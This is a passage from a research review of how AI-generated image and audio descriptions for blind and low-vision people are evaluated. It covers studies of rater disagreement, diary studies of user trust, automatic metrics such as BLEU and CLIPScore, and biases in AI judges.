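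The BLV participants preferred the professional version in 15 of 28 comparisons (53.6%), which is no better than chance. They gave it significantly higher ratings only for overall satisfaction and accuracy. Because the participants could not see the video, Venugopalan and colleagues interpret their accuracy ratings as judgements of whether the narration was plausible and consistent. Labelling these ratings "plausibility" would avoid confusing them with measures of accuracy.

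The sighted raters also judged whether the narration was relevant and covered what a blind user would need, so the split between the groups was not complete. They agreed only moderately with one another on both questions. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.56 for relevance, 0.54 for coverage and 0.55 for accuracy, compared with 0.72 for timing. So even when sighted raters can see the video, they can disagree about whether a description is true nearly as much as about whether it is useful.

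The professional narrations came from two teams, each with one blind and one sighted writer. The sighted writer drafted the script and fitted it to the pauses. The blind writer then listened to the whole video and checked that the story was clear before approving it. Compared with Muehlbradt and Kane's pairs, the blind writers had a smaller role in the first draft but a definite say over the final version.

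### Disagreement among BLV people

Comparisons between blind and sighted people can hide disagreement within each group. In the first round of An and colleagues' study, which had eight participants, three pairs of participants rated the same descriptions, and the two members of a pair agreed only 22%, 41% and 38% of the time. Their scores varied most for sufficiency and conciseness.

Some of the differences may come from a person's history of sight. Two of the first six participants liked descriptions that mentioned colours, because they could use remembered colours to imagine the scene, while others considered colours irrelevant. An and colleagues attribute this difference to past experience of sight, but according to their table, all six became visually impaired at the age of seven or later. The two who liked colours were the oldest when this happened, at 16 and 20. How long someone could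 see may therefore matter more than whether they ever could, but six people are too few to settle it.

Colours can also make people easier to tell apart, which is why one of Li and colleagues' BLV participants liked a description of arm wrestling that gave the colour of each man's shirt.

Other differences are harder to attribute to eyesight. In An and colleagues' study, one participant wanted distances in steps and another wanted them in metres. Given the same pair of descriptions, one participant chose the longer because it made them more cautious, while another chose the shorter because it was easier to remember. A participant who had asked for "clear, structured templates" in the first round rejected the template in the second, saying it sounded unnatural. People can't always predict their own preferences, so an evaluator learns more by letting them hear the alternatives than by asking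 what they would like.

Preferences also change with the material. Several participants in Venugopalan and colleagues' study liked the AI's denser narration for travel or action videos and the professionals' concise style for vlogs with a lot of talking. The near tie between the two versions therefore doesn't mean that people were indifferent.

The situation also affects what people want to know about still images. Muehlbradt and Kane give the example of a photograph of a family at dinner, where a reader of a food blog probably wants to know about the food, while a friend on social media wants to know about the people. They also review earlier research in which BLV users wanted to know the impression that clothes make in fashion pictures, the humour in memes, and the quality, time and place of photographs they were about to share. For video, Venugopalan and colleagues say that audiences differ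 over how much visual style a description should convey and whether it should stay strictly objective, citing research by Jiang, Stangl and colleagues (2024) on what BLV people want in different viewing scenarios.

Studies of "BLV preferences" can be hard to compare because their participants differ. Of Li and colleagues' 40 BLV viewers, 34 were legally blind with some measurable vision and six were completely blind. In Huh and colleagues' study, 16 of the 20 BLV raters were totally blind. An and colleagues recruited their first six participants from one national school for the blind, and seven of their eight participants were aged 48 to 55. If these studies reach different conclusions about detail or colour, their samples could be the reason.

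Because BLV people disagree with each other, a sighted proxy rater can agree with a BLV person more often than another BLV person would. If a share p of BLV people prefer description A to description B, two BLV people chosen at random will make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 58% when p is 70%. In that case, a sighted rater who always chooses A will agree with a randomly chosen BLV person 70% of the time.

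Modest agreement between sighted and BLV raters therefore doesn't prove that the sighted raters are poor proxies. But a sighted rater who correctly identifies the majority's choice doesn't help the other 30% of BLV users. If p is 0.5, there is no majority to identify, so it is sensible to let people choose.

### Sighted annotators with instructions from BLV people

An's team later used the same interviews to prepare a much larger evaluation with sighted annotators, *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025). They explain that recruiting enough blind and low-vision people was impractical, and accept that sighted people can't authentically judge a blind or low-vision person's experience. So they replaced the ratings that depended most on that experience with ones that a sighted person could check against the photograph.

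| What BLV participants rated | What sighted annotators rated instead |
|---|---|
| Whether the description reduced their fear | Whether it identified hazards, and whether it made anything up |
| Whether they could act on it | Whether its directions were correct, and whether its distances were |
| Sufficiency, conciseness and overall quality | The same three qualities |

Twenty-five sighted annotators then rated 2,112 descriptions, with two or three people rating each one. They were clearly better placed to judge directions and made-up hazards than BLV listeners, who couldn't check them. The BLV ratings from the interviews also couldn't measure the danger of made-up content, because the researchers had removed descriptions containing it before the participants heard them.

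Fear is harder to translate into checks. One BLV participant said the descriptions did not make him less afraid because they relied on visual clues. A description that tells him to turn at the red awning could name every hazard correctly and pass both of the checks used as proxies for fear, yet still be no use to him.

Kim and colleagues left sufficiency and conciseness unchanged, even though BLV participants' scores had varied most on these qualities. Averaging two or three sighted scores produces a single number for each quality, which does not show the disagreement.

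Some of the disagreement among participants had already been lost when the researchers turned the interviews into guidelines. Kim and colleagues report that participants strongly preferred the template and consistently favoured descriptions edited by humans. In An and colleagues' account of the same round, four BLV participants each made three choices about the template and three about human editing. They chose the template eight times out of twelve and the human-edited version seven times. One participant rejected the template all three times, but the sighted annotators worked with descriptions in that format.

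## What blind people trust when they use these systems daily

Unlike the raters in the experiments, someone who uses an app at home can often check an answer against the object, and may find out later if it was wrong. This could make them more sceptical than a rater, or at least better at catching errors. The best evidence comes from diary studies, in which people use an app for days or weeks and record how each use went.

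### Two weeks with one app

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues collected their diaries between October and December 2024. They built an iPhone app that worked much like Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI. The user took a photograph, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date, generated the descriptions and answers.

The 20 participants used the app for two weeks, with a daily reminder, and produced 551 entries. About two-thirds of the use was in homes, but one participant checked on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill, and another tried to work out the buttons above his plane seat. After each use, participants could fill in a short survey. They rated their satisfaction from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied) and their trust in the information from 1 (not at all trustworthy) to 5 (extremely trustworthy),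 and wrote down what they had wanted to know and any problems.

Participants completed the survey for 446 entries. Satisfaction averaged 4.13 and trust 3.76. Only 26 entries got a trust rating below 3.

The researchers judged accuracy separately, by comparing the app's output with the photographs. They found no invented details in 505 of the 550 opening descriptions. The answers to questions were much less accurate. Participants asked 626 questions, and the researchers judged that 549 could be answered from the photographs.

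| Response to an answerable question | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Partly correct, with nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Abstention | 59 | 10.8% |
| Question ignored, or technical failure | 22 | 4.0% |

Of the app's answers, 122 (22.2%) contained false information. The app did worst on questions about text. It answered 64 of these 156 questions correctly or partly correctly and gave false information for 54. These errors were often small, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or a mix-up between 100 mg and 200 mg of a medicine.

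The correctness codes have weaknesses. Three researchers coded two participants' diaries together and divided up the rest, and one reviewed all the codes. The team reports no measure of how often they agreed. The researchers could see the photograph but not the object, so they could only judge whether an answer matched the picture. If the app read out half a menu, they coded the answer as partly correct, although a listener may not realise that anything is missing. The table also leaves out the 77 questions that could not be answered from the photographs. Since the app often gave confident-sounding answers about unreadable text, the 22.2% figure may understate how often users heard something false.

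### Did trust follow correctness?

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues don't report average trust separately for correct and false answers, though they had both kinds of data for most entries. Trust and correctness seem only loosely related. Participants asked about 1.7 questions per conversation, so the 26 entries with low trust would contain about 43 answers if they were typical. Most of the 122 false answers therefore probably came in entries that users rated 3 or higher, or didn't rate. This estimate is rough because some conversations were much longer than others. Each rating also covers a whole entry, so someone who hears an accurate description, two correct answers and a false one could reasonably give it a 4.

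Low trust ratings typically came from people who found the error at once, by acting on the answer or asking someone sighted. One participant asked whether there was blue mould on some cheese, and the app replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby saw the mould. If the friend had not been there, the answer might well have earned a high rating. The app gave another participant the wrong position for a button on a car stereo.

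Participants gave low ratings more often for reading text than for other tasks. The researchers attribute this to the app's inconsistency. It read some labels in full, summarised others, and refused to read some letters. Blind users can easily tell when the app refuses, but not when it gives a wrong cooking time. They can therefore trust the app less for an error-prone task even if they miss most of the errors.

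One participant gradually stopped cross-checking because the app kept being right. But being right on one task may not justify trusting the app on another, because 92% of the opening descriptions had no errors, while only 41% of the questions about text got a correct or partly correct answer. Someone who learned to trust the app from its descriptions might also trust it to read small print, though the study didn't test this.

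The ratings also depend on who gave them and in what circumstances. All the participants were experienced users of such apps, and they knew that researchers would read their entries. The researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. One participant supplied 45 of the 446 ratings and another only four, so heavy users count for more in the averages. Participants also chose their own questions. If they avoided questions they expected the app to get wrong, their average trust would be higher than for a random set of questions.

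Politeness may raise ratings too. In a lab session that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues ran before their diary study, one participant told Be My AI that its response was helpful, although she had not found the door using the app's responses alone. The researchers suggest that participants may have wanted to stay positive about the technology they were testing.

### An earlier diary study with a weaker model

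Some of the same researchers had already run a similar study with an older kind of model. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024) analysed 316 entries that 16 blind and low-vision people made over two weeks. Their app could describe a photograph but not answer questions or read text. Participants' trust ratings, which the researchers meant to capture willingness to act on a description, averaged 2.43 on a four-point scale. Satisfaction averaged 2.76 out of 5.

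The researchers scored each description from 1 to 3 for how well it matched what a sighted person would see. More than a third (114) got the lowest score. Participants gave significantly higher trust ratings to more accurate descriptions, in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants.

Participants may have caught these errors more easily because they often knew the answer already. In 38 entries, they photographed something familiar to test the app. One man photographed his kitchen sink and was disappointed that the description missed the dishes and silverware. Another participant took many of her photographs around the neighbourhood where she had lived for six years, which gave her a good sense of how reliable the app was.

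Trust was higher in the later study, at 3.07 after the researchers converted it to the four-point scale. *Lost in Instructions* (2026), a study of blind people's use of product manuals, reviews both diary studies and credits richer descriptions with shaping trust, satisfaction and willingness to adopt the apps in the second. But the newer descriptions were also more accurate, and users could ask questions about them, so comparing the studies can't separate these causes. The comparison also can't show whether trust still rises and falls with accuracy from one answer to the next. Only the 2024 study tested that, and its model made mistakes much more often.

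Participants highly trusted some inaccurate descriptions because they could work out what the descriptions meant. One participant photographed a church pew, and the system described "a white device" on a wood cabinet. She concluded that the device was probably white paper and that she had found sermon notes, and she rated her trust in the description 3 out of 4. The researchers' accuracy score compares the description with the picture, so it doesn't measure what a user can learn from a wrong description by combining it with what she already knows.

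### Making sense of a wrong caption

Reasoning from context can also lead people to accept a completely wrong description. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) showed this with much older technology in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*. They gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with computer-generated captions, four of which were completely wrong, and warned them that the captions would sometimes be mistaken.

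A tweet from Hillary Clinton said that some people thought "our best days are behind us" and urged readers to prove them wrong. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant made sense of the caption by imagining an older man on the skateboard. Another tweet linked to an article about Italy's treatment of gay people. Its picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the caption described someone holding a tennis racquet. A participant guessed that the tennis player might be gay.

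What people said about their trust didn't always match what they did. The participant who imagined the older skateboarder said she trusted the captions only 50% and had her daughter check pictures before she retweeted them. Yet she said she would probably have retweeted this one based on the caption.

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired Twitter users to test whether wording could make people more suspicious. Everyone saw the same ten tweets and captions. Some captions came with positive wording, such as an 80% chance that the picture showed a cat, and others with negative wording, such as a 20% chance that the caption was wrong. Two of the four versions used percentages, and the other two used phrases such as "I'm really confident".

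When a caption clashed with its tweet, negative wording reduced trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale. It also lowered people's ratings of how much the caption helped them understand the image, from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5. When the caption fitted the tweet, negative wording raised these helpfulness ratings from 3.8 to 4.0. Percentages and phrases worked about equally well.

MacLeod and colleagues considered this ideal, because people relied less on the captions that clashed with the tweets and more on the others. But a caption can fit its tweet and still be wrong. One of the four fitting captions, below a tweet about wildlife photographs, described a bear swimming when the picture showed two otters. Another wrongly mentioned broccoli in a dish of pasta with pesto. Negative wording seems to have made people pay more attention to whether a caption fitted its context. This helped here because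 all four clashing captions were at least partly wrong, but it would not help people notice errors in captions that fit.

The effects were also small, and less certain than the paper suggests. Its published statistics imply that the researchers treated each person's four ratings as if they came from four different people, which makes chance differences more likely to look significant.

In Huh and colleagues' later experiment, cautious answers also lowered trust. Some users still want the app to express doubt. A participant in the 2026 diary study wanted it to use phrases such as "I can't be too sure, but based on what I see". These findings are compatible, because a warning is of little use unless it lowers trust in the answer.

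Newer models, however, make fewer odd errors, such as describing a skateboarder in a political tweet. Their typical error is more plausible, such as a wrong dose on a medicine label, so users have fewer odd descriptions to explain away but also fewer clues that something is wrong. Researchers have tried to supply such clues in other ways. *Beyond Being Accurate*, a review by Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026), describes ImageExplorer, which lets people explore an image by touch, layer by layer. Blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they used it than when they read captions.

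### How people check answers

Blind and low-vision people check AI answers by using their other senses, retaking the photograph from another angle or against another background, and running the same image through several apps, according to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025). When the stakes are high, they often ask a sighted person. These checks are useful to the extent that they add evidence the original answer didn't contain.

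Asking again is the easiest. One of Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' participants asked about colours a couple of times, especially blacks, greys and navies, and trusted the answer if it stayed the same. This works better for some errors than for others. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is right 75% of the time and repeats a right answer 95% of the time. If it is guessing when it is wrong, it might repeat the same wrong answer only 20% of the time. Two matching answers then raise the chance that it is right to 93%:

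0.75 × 0.95 / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.20) = 0.93

If the model misreads a 1 as a 7 because of glare, it might repeat the error 80% of the time. Two matching answers would then raise the chance that the answer is correct to only 78%.

The wording of the second question also matters. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked whether the label actually said $69.99. The app gave correct information after challenges like this, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether it had analysed the image again or just agreed with the user.

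Comparing apps should provide more independent evidence, but if the apps run on similar models, that evidence is less independent than it seems. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues mention that both Seeing AI and Be My AI have used models like GPT-4V.

A new photograph can add information that the first one lacked. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' diary study, extra photographs solved the problem in 66% of the cases where the needed information was missing or unreadable. Retaking photographs also takes time. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in March 2025 about using AI to identify products such as food and toiletries. Most (63%) said they needed two or three photographs, and nearly half said it took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted.

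Blind people can check some answers by touch or against what they already know. One participant in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study used her cane to confirm the location of an exit door. Another heard that a bag of salad had expired in February 2024 and "knew it couldn't be that old". But some participants accepted wrong answers about microwave panels and washing machine knobs that they couldn't easily check. Sometimes people also don't want to check by touch. A participant in the 2024 study photographed a hotel bed because he didn't want to feel whether his roommate was asleep in it.

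Packaging is a particular problem because many products feel the same. One of Garg and colleagues' respondents said an app had identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which her husband is very allergic. Garg and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hong and Kacorri in which BLV people used a prototype to identify items such as soda, crisps and canned food. Participants caught only about half of the prototype's errors, even with repeated attempts, possibly because the items were similar in shape and size.

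A sighted person can settle most of these questions. Several of Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' participants said they would ask one about medication, but the survey suggests that many people don't. Of the 86 respondents, 39 said they relied on AI mostly or almost always when reading a medication label. More than half rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

This isn't necessarily careless, since over half of the respondents preferred to use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, and some found it embarrassing to discuss personal matters with other people. Relatives can also get tired of being asked, as one participant in MacLeod and colleagues' study had noticed with her daughter.

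Without a sighted person to check, blind users may not discover an error for a long time. One respondent became suspicious when a prescription seemed to be lasting too long, and called the pharmacy. Another used the wrong variety of lotion and didn't know it had left a white cast on her skin until someone told her. Respondents can report only the errors they eventually discover, so a survey can't show how many they never notice.

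### Daily trust and laboratory plausibility

Users in the 2026 diary study gave an average trust rating of 3.76 on a 1-to-5 scale, which is (3.76 − 1) / 4 = 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues' BLV raters gave 0.84 for plausibility. Daily users therefore appear more sceptical than people rating answers about strangers' photographs, though the studies used different models, questions and scales. A user who gives an answer 3 for trust may still act on it, and a lower average doesn't show that users are better at telling true answers from false ones.

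Laboratory ratings could also make people seem more sceptical than they are. Asking raters how plausible an answer is prompts them to look for faults, whereas someone making dinner just wants the cooking time. One newcomer in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study said she had no problem trusting AI, given the results she was seeing. Another participant assumed the app would not invent information about a package.

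How well a blind person's plausibility rating in a study predicts what blind users believe at home probably depends on what the answer is about. For small print, a user at home often has little more evidence than a rater in a study, so an answer that convinces one will probably convince the other. For an object's location or shape, the user can often check by touch, and the rating is then a poor guide to what they end up believing because it measures belief before any checking.

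*Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), a paper on question answering for scientific documents, draws a related lesson from the 2026 diary study: evaluators should separately consider how helpful an answer seems, whether it is correct, and how easy it is to check. "The cheese is on the top shelf" and "there is no mould on the cheese" might get the same plausibility rating in a laboratory. But a blind user at home can check the first answer by reaching up to the shelf, and might need a friend to check the second.

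## Automatic measures and AI judges built on sighted ratings

Asking people to rate answers is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on scores that a program calculates. These scores usually still depend on sighted people's judgements, although they can seem neutral because no one rates answers when the program runs. Sighted people usually wrote the texts that the program compares answers with, and researchers usually test a new score by checking how well it agrees with sighted people's ratings.

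### Scores that count shared words

A reference-based metric scores a text by its similarity to texts that people have written, known as references. One of the oldest is BLEU, which comes from machine translation and works in three steps:

1. Find the share of the new text's words that also appear in a reference, then do the same for sequences of two, three and four words.
2. Take the geometric mean of these shares. BLEU-2 stops at pairs of words and BLEU-4 at sequences of four.
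3. If the new text is shorter than the reference, multiply the result by a brevity penalty, exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the new text.

Suppose the reference is "a can of tomato soup on a counter" and a model writes "a red can of tomato soup". Five of its six words and three of its five word pairs match, so their geometric mean is √(5/6 × 3/5) = 0.71. Multiplying this by the brevity penalty, exp(1 − 8/6) = 0.72, gives a BLEU-2 score of 0.51. If another model writes "a can of chicken soup on a counter", seven of its eight words and five of its seven pairs match. With no brevity penalty, this answer scores 0.79, higher than the first, even though it names the wrong soup.

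Two other common metrics are more flexible. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, factors in how much of the reference the new text covers, and lowers the score if the matching words are in a different order. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between.

In *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences*, Kapur and Kreiss (2024) tested BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L on the 68 Wikipedia image descriptions that both sighted and blind and low-vision (BLV) people had rated. They scored each description against the others for the same image and article. Every metric correlated more strongly with the sighted ratings than with the BLV ratings, and more of the correlations with sighted ratings were statistically significant.

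One possible reason is length. The BLV raters preferred longer descriptions, but none of the metrics correlated significantly with length. Another may be the references. Sighted crowd workers wrote all of them while looking at the image, so a description scores well if it includes what those workers thought worth mentioning.

This is a small dataset from a single source, and the results for the six metrics aren't independent, because they all use the same descriptions and ratings. The sighted averages were probably also less noisy. Each description had exactly four BLV ratings, whereas the original researchers had picked these 68 descriptions because they had the most sighted ratings. Noise lowers a correlation, so part of the gap may come from noise rather than from different preferences.

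Kapur and Kreiss also tried adding references that people had written for the same image in other articles. The metrics' correlations with BLV ratings mostly fell, while their correlations with sighted ratings tended to rise, though results varied between metrics. The metrics may therefore be an even poorer guide to what BLV people want when developers use them without any context, as they often do.

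### CLIPScore and the surrounding article

A referenceless metric needs no human-written text to compare with. The best known is CLIPScore, which uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers) so that an image and a matching text point in similar directions. If **i** is the vector for the image and **d** the vector for the description, both scaled to length 1, then:

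CLIPScore = max(**i** · **d**, 0)

The product **i** · **d** is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is highest when they point the same way.

Kreiss and colleagues (2022) found that CLIPScore was good at distinguishing real pairs of images and descriptions from shuffled ones, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.43 respectively. But for the real pairs, CLIPScore did not correlate significantly with either group's ratings on any question. CLIPScore measures whether a text fits an image, and most of these descriptions fit their images.

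The researchers then tried adding the article. If **a** is the article's vector and **u** is the difference **i** − **a**, rescaled to length 1, the new score is:

**d** · **a** + **d** · **u**

The first part measures how well the description fits the article, and the second how well it captures what the image adds to the article. (Without the rescaling, the article would cancel out, leaving **d** · **i** again.) The table shows the correlations with ratings of overall quality.

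| Raters | CLIPScore | CLIPScore with the article |
|---|---|---|
| BLV | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Sighted, before seeing the image | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Sighted, after seeing the image | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Adding the article improved the measure's correlation with every group's ratings, but least with those of BLV raters. With 68 descriptions, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be significant at the 5% level, so the 0.20 could be due to chance. A developer who checked the new version only against ratings from sighted people who had seen the image would get the most encouraging of the three results.

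A later test in *ContextRef* casts doubt on whether the new version uses the article properly. Swapping the articles around should have lowered the scores, but the score fell for only 44% of the descriptions in the paper's test set.

Kreiss and colleagues also tested SPURTS, a metric that scores the text without using the image. It correlated significantly with BLV people's overall ratings, but mainly because both gave longer descriptions higher scores. Length alone explained 15.2% of the variation in the BLV ratings, and adding SPURTS raised this only to 16.6%. SPURTS also tended to give higher scores to descriptions that BLV raters thought contained too much irrelevant information. A developer who looked only at the overall correlation could wrongly conclude that SPURTS measures what BLV people value.

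CLIP also crops the image to the centre, which may remove a label that a blind photographer caught at the edge. It cuts off text after 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it would probably miss the end of a GPT-4V answer of average length (73 words) in the study by Huh and colleagues.

### Metrics that use the image agree with raters who have seen it

CLIPScore uses the image, so it resembles a sighted rater who can check the text against it. In *ContextRef*, the metric's correlation with sighted people's ratings was 0.17 higher for the ratings they gave after seeing the image than for those they gave before. When the researchers removed the descriptions that at least one rater had flagged as possibly wrong, this gap shrank to 0.03. It shrank from 0.17 to 0.09 for the version of CLIPScore that includes the article, and from 0.13 to 0.05 for a similar metric based on another model, BLIP-2.

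Most of the gap therefore came from errors that people could notice only after seeing the image. This makes CLIPScore better suited to measuring correctness than plausibility.

Another type of metric in *ContextRef* scores a description by the probability a language model assigns to it, given the image and the article. These metrics agreed about equally well with the ratings people gave before seeing the image and those they gave after. However, repeating a description word for word raised its score, which is a serious flaw because a screen-reader user would have to hear everything twice. Additional training stopped CLIP's scores from rising with repetition, but their correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.30.

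Researchers have increasingly replaced such formulas with language models that grade answers. In the VizWiz-LF study of 2024, a GPT-4 judge's grades had a correlation of at most 0.46 with sighted raters' correctness scores. GPT-4 is now far out of date, and the sighted raters' scores were also noisy, since each answer apparently had only one correctness rating.

### Judges that favour informative answers

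Newer judges are often vision-language models that are given an image, a question and two answers, and choose the better answer. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested how much these judges use the image in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. They compared the judges' choices with those of people who had seen the image, then repeated the comparison without giving the judges the image.

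Giving AI judges the image made little difference. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six models and two benchmarks, the image never improved accuracy by more than about four percentage points.

The judges were mostly choosing the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or detail. To measure this, Zou and colleagues divided the pairs into those where people had preferred the more informative answer and those where they had preferred the less informative one. Their measure of informativeness bias is the difference in the judge's accuracy:

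bias = accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when they preferred the less informative one

For GPT-4o, the bias was 59 percentage points (85.3 − 26.3). Length explains only part of it, because the bias was still 44.6 points when the two answers were about equally long.

In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly stated that the picture didn't show the name, while the other gave a name and claimed that it was on a bench. The judge chose the made-up name. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the name couldn't be determined from the image, so it was able to check the answer but didn't do so when judging.

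This is the same choice between a justified abstention and an invented answer that matters so much for VizWiz questions. The benchmark understates the problem because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of its pairs. If they had preferred it in half the pairs, GPT-4o's overall accuracy would be 0.5 × 85.3 + 0.5 × 26.3 = 56%. If they had preferred it in 60%, its accuracy would be 50%, no better than chance.

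Zou and colleagues assume that people who preferred the less informative answer did so because it was more correct. Some may have found it clearer or less tiresome. The informativeness labels also came from GPT-4o, although other models showed similar biases.

The team improved the judge by having it correct both answers against the image, merge them into one reference, and compare the original answers with that reference. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the difficult pairs from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below chance.

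A judge with this bias resembles the BLV raters who told Huh and colleagues that detail made an answer seem more correct. But those raters also disliked details they had no use for, which the judge apparently rewards. It might therefore reproduce blind people's mistakes about truth without reflecting their views on relevance.

### Errors that newer judges miss

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may use the image more. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5, all from early 2026. They took good answers to 600 prompts about images and added errors, such as a wrong colour or an object that wasn't in the image. People checked that each change was a real error but not an absurdly obvious one.

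| How the model judged | Planted errors missed, across models and instructions |
|---|---|
| Scored one answer on its own | 24.6–47.6% |
| Scored an answer against a correct one | 15.1–21.8% |
| Chose between the correct and the altered answer | 11.6–22.8% |

AI judges did better when they had a correct answer to compare with, much as BLV raters may have spotted some of Gemini's mistakes when ranking three answers together. Asking the judges to score specific qualities separately also helped. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and judges sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score.

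The results for single answers may overstate how well the judges detect errors, because Khan and colleagues counted any change in score as noticing the error. Scores also changed after harmless edits, such as paraphrases. In one set-up with the lowest miss rate, the judge changed its score for 75.4% of the errors and 73.7% of the harmless edits. A change in score was therefore almost no evidence of an error, though scores may have dropped further for real errors.

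In direct comparisons, the judges rated two equally good answers as equal at most 22.5% of the time. Using such a judge to compare two good systems could therefore produce a clear winner even when neither is better.

### When the standard is a sighted expert

*Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (Do, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with 25 people as raters of audio description. The study used ten complete videos, each with one description by a volunteer and two by AI models. Three sighted accessibility experts rated all 30 descriptions on six qualities, including accuracy, timing and whether the narration picked out the most important things. Their consensus, or the median if all three disagreed, was treated as the correct rating.

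Everyone else got 2 points for matching the expert rating, 1 for being one step away and 0 for anything further off. The researchers then estimated each rater's ability with a method from educational testing, the partial credit model:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability of getting k points on an item, θ is the rater's ability, and δₖ is the difficulty of getting from k − 1 points to k. This separates good raters from those who happened to get easy items.

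Human raters did slightly better than models on most qualities, but the two groups overlapped a lot. The models' explanations were weaker. Some were too vague to act on, and one model suggested fitting narration into pauses in a clip that had none. Human raters more often identified the scene and what was wrong with it.

Two blind specialists helped develop the rating criteria, but no BLV person helped set the correct ratings, so θ measures agreement with sighted experts. A blind rater who consistently disagreed with those experts about which details matter would get a low θ, as would an inattentive rater. Using sighted experts as the standard is reasonable for judging accuracy, which requires seeing the video, but much less reasonable for deciding what to prioritise.

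Blind reviewers can also find errors without seeing the video. One of the specialists, who checks audio description professionally, noticed that a description of two eagles would confuse listeners because it became unclear which eagle was which.

### A model judging on behalf of a blind student

In *AD4EDU*, Psychias and Gao (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge descriptions of university lecture slides for "a blind student who cannot see the screen". The model was shown a 16-second clip and chose between two descriptions. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, and its choice changed with the order in 14.7% of cases.

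Four BLV raters then listened to 400 other pairs and gave their own preferences. The table shows how often several automatic judgements agreed with each rater, leaving out ties.

| Judgement | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 73.5% | 57.1% | 73.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.5% | 56.3% | 74.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.5, scoring against accessibility rules | 72.6% | 53.7% | 67.2% | 60.8% |
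| chrF, which counts shared sequences of letters | 62.3% | 65.6% | 57.7% | 58.6% |

On average, GPT-5.6 agreed with a BLV rater 67.4% of the time and Claude Opus 5 65.6% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the other three BLV raters. The two models therefore matched a BLV rater's judgements about as well as other BLV raters did, but this is a low bar because the four raters agreed so little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.14). For rater 2, counting letters worked better than any of the three models.

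The models did much better when the raters agreed. On the 57 pairs where all four BLV raters made the same choice, every judge-based measure matched them more than 87% of the time. This fits earlier studies, in which sighted and BLV people agreed about clear differences in quality and disagreed about closer choices.

The rule-based judge also disagreed systematically with the raters about one quality, length. When two descriptions differed in length, its length score matched the raters' choices only 16.5% of the time. The rules favoured shorter descriptions, but the raters usually chose the longer one, even though the researchers had designed it to add no information. By comparison, when the descriptions differed in whether they named what the lecturer was pointing at, the judge's score for that quality matched the raters' choices 89.1% of the time.

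The raters heard each description separately, so a long one never made them miss what the lecturer was saying. Students in a real lecture might not want longer descriptions. Still, a developer who trusted the judge on length would have gone against these raters in about five cases out of six.

Psychias and Gao also trained models on preferences that came partly from the Gemini judge. With training, one model's average score from the rule-based judge rose from 5.37 to 6.32 out of 10. But when two other AI judges compared that model's descriptions from before and after training, neither found a clear improvement. BLV people did not help choose the training examples, so a higher score from an AI judge is weak evidence that blind students would benefit.

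### How to test a simulated blind rater

Gemini's instructions in the lecture study were to reject anything the clip didn't support, which requires the image, and to decide what would help a student who couldn't see it. Sighted people find the second task difficult even when researchers tell them to imagine having only a description. It's unclear whether a model with the image can do it better than they can, and the answer probably differs between plausibility and relevance.

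For plausibility, the simplest solution is to withhold the image from the model. A person who has seen the image may remember it, but a model with no record of it can't use what it showed. Even so, the model's judgements may not match a blind person's. Zou and colleagues found that informativeness bias grew by up to 18.6 percentage points when judges weren't given the image. In the study by He and colleagues, sighted people without the image also accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but nobody has shown that models and BLV people accept the same ones.

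If a model is given the image but asked to rate answers as if it didn't have it, an evaluator can test whether the image still affects its ratings without any BLV raters. The evaluator writes pairs of answers that differ in one detail that only the image could settle, such as an expiry date of 6 May or 8 May, and varies which date is true. Someone without the image should find the true and false dates equally plausible on average. If the model rates the true ones higher, it is still using the image.

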